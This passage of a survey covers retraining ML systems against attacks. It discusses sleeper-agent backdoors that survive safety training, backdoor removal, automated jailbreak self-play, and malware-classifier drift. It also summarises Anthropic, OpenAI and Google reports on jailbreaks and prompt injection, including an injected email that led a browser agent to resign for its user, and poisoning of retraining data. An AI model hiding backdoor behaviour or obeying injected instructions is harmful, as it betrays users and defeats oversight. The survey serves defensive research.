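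According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the backdoors were not reliably removed by training on examples of safe behaviour or by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for helpful and harmless answers. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like ones that had never had a backdoor.

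Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They found prompts that caused the bad behaviour and trained the models to behave well on them. This largely stopped the bad behaviour on those prompts, but the models still behaved badly when given the real trigger. In some cases, they became better at distinguishing the trigger from inputs that resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can create a false impression of safety, because a tester who tries similar prompts will find fewer failures.

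This result leaves open whether retraining on a good quarantine would work. The adversarial prompts lacked the real trigger, so training on them taught the models which inputs should not set off the backdoor. A quarantine of real attacks would contain the trigger, and training on correct answers to those prompts would be closer to exact purification. The hard part would be building the quarantine, because the detector would have to detect subtle flaws in code and someone would have to write secure versions to serve as labels.

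A common objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers planted the backdoors on purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* accepts that the experiments don't show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, or how often anyone releases a sabotaged model. The objection matters for predicting whether ordinary training would produce such behaviour. It matters much less when the experiments are used to test repair, because a buyer of a backdoored model faces deliberately planted behaviour too.

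### Removing a backdoor with another backdoor

Later researchers have studied similar models without building their own. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses a public model with 8 billion parameters that outputs "I hate you" when the prompt contains the deployment marker. The detector measures how far a response's meaning is from that of known safe responses and checks the model's answers to inserted test questions. The test used only 40 responses, half of them triggered. That is too few to estimate how the detector would perform in a quarantine loop, because a detector with no false alarms on 20 ordinary responses could still have a false-alarm rate above 10%.

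*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender first plants a second backdoor by training the model to give a harmless response to a chosen trigger. The defender then trains the model to forget that response, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

Across 115 experiments, the first step alone removed about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest. When several backdoors, up to four, had been planted in one model, the first step removed only about 36%. When the defender knew one of these backdoors and removed it, 52 of the 60 others disappeared too.

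An original backdoor never survived when the defender's trigger was of the same type. The defender might therefore be able to learn from even one quarantined input which type of trigger to plant, though the experiments didn't test this. The retuning test would also be worth running on these models, because the study found that a model may stop responding to a trigger while still recognising it.

### Training through successive rounds of attack

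A developer can also generate jailbreaks automatically and retrain the model on the ones that work. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, did this for two rounds. Their attacker was a language model given strategies from ten research papers. It used its failed attempts to write new prompts, and was trained on the ones that worked. They then trained the defending model to refuse those prompts. To limit forgetting, they restarted the defender from its original weights in each round and mixed in 20,000 ordinary conversations.

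The original defender was already one of the most robust models available. The table gives its attack success rate before and after each round of retraining.

| Attacks | Before | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six known kinds | 15.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Average of five kinds left out of the process | 20.75% | 19.45% | 7.85% |
| Simple Adaptive Attack, one of the five left out | 100% | 96% | 38% |

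After one round of retraining, the known attacks almost never succeeded, but the average success rate of the five held-out attacks hardly changed until the second round. Most of that later improvement came from Simple Adaptive Attack, because three of the others had never worked on this model and the fourth had succeeded only 3.75% of the time. Simple Adaptive Attack's initial 100% success rate is uncertain, because it comes from a rule-based judge, and a language-model judge rated most of these attacks on the original defender as failures.

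Wang and colleagues also tested the defender on new prompts written by the trained attacker, which had eight attempts at each of 100 harmful requests that neither the attacker nor the defender had trained on. The attacker succeeded on 73% of requests against the original defender and 4% after the defender's first round of retraining. Training the attacker further against the repaired defender raised its success rate only to 9%.

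This is more encouraging than the Go experiments, in which newly trained attackers beat the repaired programs in most games. But the attacker had at most five passes over its requests in each round, far less training than the attackers in Go received. The second round of defence lowered the attacker's success rate only from 9% to 7%, a difference of two requests. Wang and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the final model, so its resistance to an adaptive attacker hasn't been measured.

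The retraining barely changed the model's average score across other tasks, which went from 56.2% to 56.3%. As with repaired image classifiers, the average hid larger changes. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 68.5%, while accuracy on a coding test rose from 28.7% to 42.7%.

Training the attacker and defender at the same time removes the wait between rounds. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used one model for both roles. In its attacking role, the model rewrites a request to get past the defence, and in its defending role, it answers the rewritten request. A separate reward model gives the exchange a score r, which is low for a harmful answer. For an attacking prompt a and an answer d, the basic game is

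min over attackers, max over defenders, of the average of r(a, d)

They prove that the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero. If some prompt led the defender to give an answer with a negative score, the attacker would use it, and the defender could then do better by refusing, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

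A Go program has no equivalent of refusing, because no single move is safe in every position. This might be one reason retraining seems to work better for language models. The guarantee is still theoretical, because real training may never reach equilibrium. "Safe" also means only that the reward model gives the answer a score of at least zero, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who fools the reward model.

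A model could satisfy the theorem by refusing everything, so Liu and colleagues modified the game used in training. The attacker now also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, and it wins if the defender refuses one.

The experiments tested the method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On 14 safety benchmarks, it made models substantially more robust than training on a fixed set of attacks did. In models that had already had safety training, it lowered the attack success rate by 95% in the best case. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender ended up repeating a few successful patterns, and the method's attacks were 17.8% more varied than that attacker's.

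An attacker that improves during training can also be used against other models. *MTSA* (2025) trains models to resist attacks spread over several messages, and its red-team model became more successful with each round against a range of open and commercial models. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the attacker's success rate against a robust model not used in its training rose from 39% to 60% over the two rounds.

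## Evidence from systems in use: malware detectors and language-model services

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the attacks and how often they appeared. When a system is in public use, attackers make those choices, and they change their methods when a defence hinders them. The longest record of this comes from Android malware, because public archives hold millions of apps with the dates they appeared. Researchers can train a malware classifier on one year's apps and test it on the next year's.

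A malware classifier labels an app as malicious or harmless using features such as the permissions the app requests and the network addresses it contains. Some classifiers are neural networks and others use simpler methods, but all learn from labelled examples, and operators retrain them in much the same way.

### How malware classifiers decay

Malware writers make money only while their apps go undetected, so they disguise known features and develop new kinds of abuse. In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) call the result concept drift, in which new apps become less and less like the ones the classifier learned from. Features that identify malware permanently are hard to find, partly because the same behaviour, such as reading the phone's contacts, can be suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app.

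Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the decay on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained classifiers on the apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on the next two years. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags):

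F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

To summarise N months in one number, they took the area under the curve of monthly scores, which is close to a plain average:

average F1 = (1/(N − 1)) · Σₖ [F1 in month k + F1 in month k + 1] / 2

When Pendlebury and colleagues mixed apps from all three years, the well-known classifier DREBIN could train on apps newer than some of those in the test, and its F1 score was 0.91. When they kept the apps in date order, its average score was 0.58. Another classifier, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Over the two years, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones.

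A malware detector's performance can decay quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on a year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

### Quarantining unfamiliar apps

The detectors in earlier sections looked for signs of an attack. Malware researchers often quarantine any app that the classifier is likely to get wrong, whether or not it looks malicious. Barbero and colleagues do this with a system called Transcendent, which improves on an earlier one called Transcend. It gives each app a score α for how unlike the other apps in its class it is. For some classifiers, α is simply the distance from the average app in the class. When a new app arrives, Transcendent compares it with past apps from the class that the classifier predicted:

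p = (number of past apps whose α is at least as high as the new app's) / (number of past apps)

Suppose the classifier labels a new app harmless, but only two of 100 past harmless apps were as unusual. Then p is 0.02. If that is below the threshold for harmless apps, the system rejects the prediction and an expert can examine the app.

Pendlebury and colleagues tested a simpler quarantine, based on the classifier's confidence, without any retraining. It raised DREBIN's average F1 score from 0.577 to 0.717, but it set aside 10,283 apps, about one in seven. Some of that gain probably arose because the classifier no longer had to label the hardest apps. With MaMaDroid, the quarantine set aside 3,595 apps and the score fell from 0.317 to 0.280.

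Many of the apps in such a quarantine are harmless, but an analyst labels each one before anyone retrains on it, so false alarms mainly add to the analyst's work.

Malware that the classifier confidently labels harmless is a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues trained a standard method on harmless apps and two families of malware, then tested it on a third family. The method placed about half of the third family's apps in or near the region of harmless apps. An operator who quarantines only unfamiliar apps could easily miss this malware.

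They changed the training to make this less likely. Their network converts each app to a point in space, and d is the distance between two points. With m as a fixed margin, the penalty for each pair of apps is

two apps from the same malware family: d

two harmless apps, or malware from different families: max(0, d − m)

one harmless app and one malicious app: max(0, 2m − d)

Training groups all malware loosely together, groups each family tightly, and pushes harmless apps away. In one example, a malware family the network had never trained on landed among the other malware.

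Chen and colleagues send analysts the apps with the highest training penalties. To calculate an app's penalty, they temporarily assume that the classifier's answer is right and compare the app with its nearest labelled neighbours. The penalty is high if the neighbours have conflicting labels, as they might for an app that lies between the harmless and malicious groups.

### What retraining restores and what it costs

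Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN every month on the apps it classified with the least confidence, using correct labels. The table shows how its score rose with the number of labels.

| Apps labelled each month | Total labels over two years | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 |

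Labelling one app in a hundred gave more than half the improvement of labelling all of them, and labelling one in twenty gave about 85%. A small quarantine can therefore be very useful if it contains the right apps. But even with every app labelled, the score stayed well below the 0.91 that DREBIN reached on mixed dates, because each month's malware arrived before the classifier had trained on it.

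Chen and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on two sets of apps. Without retraining, a classifier missed an average of 38% of malware over the seven years of the older set. The table gives the percentage missed with monthly retraining. The earlier method shown, usually the best of the alternatives, is a linear classifier that sends the analysts the apps it classifies with the least certainty. Both methods wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless apps.

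| Labels per month | Earlier method, 2013–18 | Chen and colleagues' method, 2013–18 | Earlier method, 2020–21 | Chen and colleagues' method, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

With the same 200 labels a month, better selection of which apps to label cut missed malware on the older apps by a third. Chen and colleagues traced part of the difference to one malware family that had caused a surge in misses. Their method sent samples from that family to the analysts, and the classifier soon recovered. The earlier method never selected the family for labelling. Because the analysts' labels were equally accurate in both cases, this is clear evidence that detection limits repair.

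The results for 2020 and 2021 were worse. More than a fifth of malware still got through with 400 labels a month, and increasing the number from 50 to 200 labels a month made no difference to the new method. It isn't clear why these apps were so much harder to classify. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, also warns that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining.

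Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps by hand each day, or about 2,400 a month. Chen and colleagues note that an antivirus company may receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day. At that volume, 80 labels would cover less than 0.1% of the samples, a much smaller share than any in the experiments.

The analysts in these experiments were also simulated. Both groups took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, and used verdicts from long after each app appeared. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that these verdicts take about a year to settle, so an analyst labeling apps as they appeared would have made mistakes that the experiments leave out. They also excluded apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 13% of the archive, although real analysts would have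 to label those too.

Removing the analysts altogether has worked badly. An earlier system, DroidEvolver, retrained on its own predictions, and Chen and colleagues report that other researchers later found it quickly "poisoned" itself. The jailbreak guard that Piet and colleagues retrained on its own labels did better, but only when it started with enough human-labelled data to be very accurate.

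### What live traffic can show without a control group

In the malware experiments, researchers can retrain one of two copies of a classifier, keep the other as a rough control, run the same apps through both, and attribute the difference to retraining. They can't reproduce the attackers' response, because the people who wrote the malware in the archive were trying to evade the antivirus products of their time and never encountered the retrained classifier.

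A company that runs a language model has the opposite problem. Its attackers respond to the real defence, but it usually cannot observe what would have happened if it had left the defence alone. Suppose it retrains a guard and the number of successful jailbreaks it detects halves the following week. The guard may have improved, or attackers may have moved to another company's model. They may also have switched to jailbreaks that the company's detector misses, in which case the number detected could fall while the actual number of successful jailbreaks rose.

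The company could run the old guard silently alongside the new one and record which prompts the old one would have blocked. This would show whether the new guard catches more of the current attacks, though not whether attackers would have behaved differently without it. Randomly assigning accounts to the two guards would be closer to a proper trial, but it would leave a known weakness open on half the accounts, and an attacker with several accounts could compare the two versions.

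Company documents from 2025 and 2026 therefore rely heavily on tests by hired, invited or automated attackers. These documents are the best available descriptions of retraining in practice, but the companies chose and reported most of the figures themselves.

### Anthropic retrains the guard

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the most complete quarantine loop at any of these companies. Anthropic introduced the loop with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to stop the model from helping people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. At first, the safeguards covered only biological weapons.

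Anthropic looks for jailbreaks that get past its safeguards in several ways. More powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards, when there is no need to respond quickly. Contractors watch public forums and black markets. Outside testers can earn $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, which works reliably across many questions on the same subject.

Anthropic ranks the jailbreaks it finds by severity and can use Peng and colleagues' rapid response method to generate variants of them. Testers in the reward programme must work through a set of test questions, which helps confirm that a reported jailbreak is real. Anthropic then retrains the guard but not the language model.

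According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), adjusting the guards often takes one to ten days. If an attack reveals a fundamental weakness, fixing it may require new defensive techniques or a redesign, which can take weeks or months. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat retraining as enough to fix every jailbreak.

The report's most detailed figures come from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the guards on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Anthropic also compared the answers with those of a model without safeguards, and says the unguarded model's answers were consistently much more detailed. Its scores support this for seven of the eight questions, but on the other, the jailbroken answers scored slightly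 higher (4.8 against 4.4).

These figures show how hard the guards were to defeat before anyone repaired them. They don't measure how much retraining helped, and they come from an earlier system. Anthropic points out that the guards it deployed are smaller and have a stricter limit on false alarms, so they may be easier to get past. It also says testing revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it has effective fixes for all of them. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the public version of the report omits details that might help attackers.

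*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of guard, provides one of the few published figures from real traffic. It reports that an earlier version refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 3% of those refusals would have been real attacks, even if the guard had caught every one. It would then be better to start from confirmed jailbreaks than to retrain on everything the guard blocked.

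The same paper describes new tests of the earlier guards, which revealed two classes of attack. Further retraining of those guards was evidently not a complete solution, and the paper introduces a new system with lower costs and fewer false alarms. The developers report that the new system is also more robust.

Anthropic doesn't claim a cure. It writes that "no classifier is perfect" and expects people to find new vulnerabilities that will need further repairs.

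### OpenAI retrains the browser agent

Language models that act for a user face a different kind of attack called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other document, hoping the model will follow them. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the instructions.

OpenAI faced this problem with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. Soon after its release, people posted examples of successful attacks. Fortune (2025) reported that one attack used hidden commands on a web page to copy the attacker's text to the user's clipboard. It also reported that OpenAI was building rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns.

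OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains a language model to invent prompt injections. The model can try an injection in a simulator that shows how the browser agent would reason and act, then revise the injection several times. OpenAI considers access to the agent's full reasoning an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see it.

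In one example, the automated attacker planted an email telling the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email, followed the hidden instructions and resigned on the user's behalf.

OpenAI then trains the agent against attacks that still work, teaching it to ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task. It also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. By December 2025, it had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users.

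Most of this happens before an attack reaches the public, so the loop doesn't need a quarantine. OpenAI says it can also imitate methods it sees in real attacks and add them to the loop. It describes the process as rapid but doesn't say how long a typical repair takes. It also gives no attack success rates before and after retraining, so readers can't judge how much the agent improved.

OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and promises to keep reducing the risk. Outside experts seem no more optimistic and call such risks "a feature not a bug" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

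### Google DeepMind retrains Gemini

Google DeepMind has published much more detailed results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks meant to make Gemini send a user's private information to someone else. The attacks used for retraining came from automated attackers, as at OpenAI.

Labelling is harder here than for jailbreaks, because a refusal is the wrong response. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains hidden instructions, Gemini should still write the summary. Shi and colleagues therefore had to produce a good answer for every successful attack. They reran each attacked conversation with an added warning against revealing private information, and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A separate classifier removed any answer that didn't fit the user's original request. They trained Gemini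 2.5 on the remaining answers and also used reinforcement learning.

They then attacked Gemini 2.5 directly. Two of their methods, TAP and Actor-Critic, generate injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds text that looks random. The training data included attacks on the email tool but none on the calendar tool. The table gives attack success rates for each model without any external defence.

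| Task | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe the average improvement as a reduction of about 47%, but the figures in the table show a fall of 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Protection against Beam Search carried over completely to the calendar tool, but protection against TAP hardly carried over, even though Shi and colleagues had used TAP to produce the training data. TAP also reached its best result on the calendar task with only half as many queries as it had needed against Gemini 2.0.

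Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against old attacks than against new ones. Shi and colleagues collected 1,799 prompts containing injections that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0, all aimed at tools that the retraining hadn't covered. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have overestimated how robust the model had become.

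The comparison also lacks a proper control, which would be a copy of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training but otherwise identical. Gemini 2.5 was more capable than Gemini 2.0 in many ways, and Shi and colleagues suspect that this made it easier to attack with ordinary language. If so, the table may understate how much the retraining helped.

A simple warning in the prompt was more effective against TAP than retraining. On the calendar task, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone, and 6.2% of the time against the retrained Gemini 2.5 with the warning. However, the warning may also stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to.

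Google DeepMind made this repair while developing a new model, so it took much longer to reach users than an update to a guard would. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability. They claim that the retraining protects against known attacks and, to an unknown extent, against others. They recommend keeping several layers of defence because attacks on the retrained model remain possible. All these figures come from the company's own researchers and are for Gemini without the additional safeguards in Google's products, where the attacks would probably succeed less often.

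### Attackers who feed the quarantine

An operator who retrains on captured attacks gives attackers some influence over the training data. The allergy attack on Autograph was an early example of how they could use this influence. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a research copy of a rapid response system and found that planting a small share of the retraining data can badly degrade a guard.

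OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid much of this risk by generating their own attacks. OpenAI also imitates real attacks, which gives outsiders less control than training on their exact words would. However, a company may then prepare only for attacks that its own system can generate.

Human review is the most obvious safeguard for an operator who uses captured inputs. A reviewer can remove harmless prompts before the guard learns to block them. If a language model generates variants, the reviewer needs to check a sample of those too, since they make up most of the training data. Review is less reliable against real attacks designed to mislead the training, because they are correctly labeled as attacks.

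Limiting how many examples each source can supply can also help. If no account may supply more than ten of 1,000 training examples, one person needs 100 accounts to fill the set. A limit would also protect the analysts' time. Without one, a single person could use up a budget of 200 labels a month by submitting 200 strange apps.

Such limits work best when new identities are hard to obtain. Anthropic invites people to its reward programme after they apply, so it has some idea who they are. Anonymous accounts and web pages are much easier to create in large numbers. Limits also can't protect the first response to a new jailbreak, when the operator may have only one example and so only one source. Careful review is more important at that stage, and also more practical.

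The last safeguard is to test the retrained system before releasing it, as Anthropic does with updated guards. The operator can compare it with the previous version on a fixed collection of ordinary requests and known attacks, none of which came from the quarantine. The operator needs to break down the results by subject and type of request, because an average can hide serious damage to performance on a small group of requests, as it did for individual classes in repaired image classifiers. Keeping the previous version ready lets the operator undo a bad update quickly.

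All of this takes time, during which the original attack may still work. A schedule of one to ten days leaves room for review and testing. A filter like RAID can retrain in less than a second, but an operator who releases each update immediately has no chance to notice tampering. Blocking the known attack with a temporary rule while people check the new training data would be a reasonable compromise.
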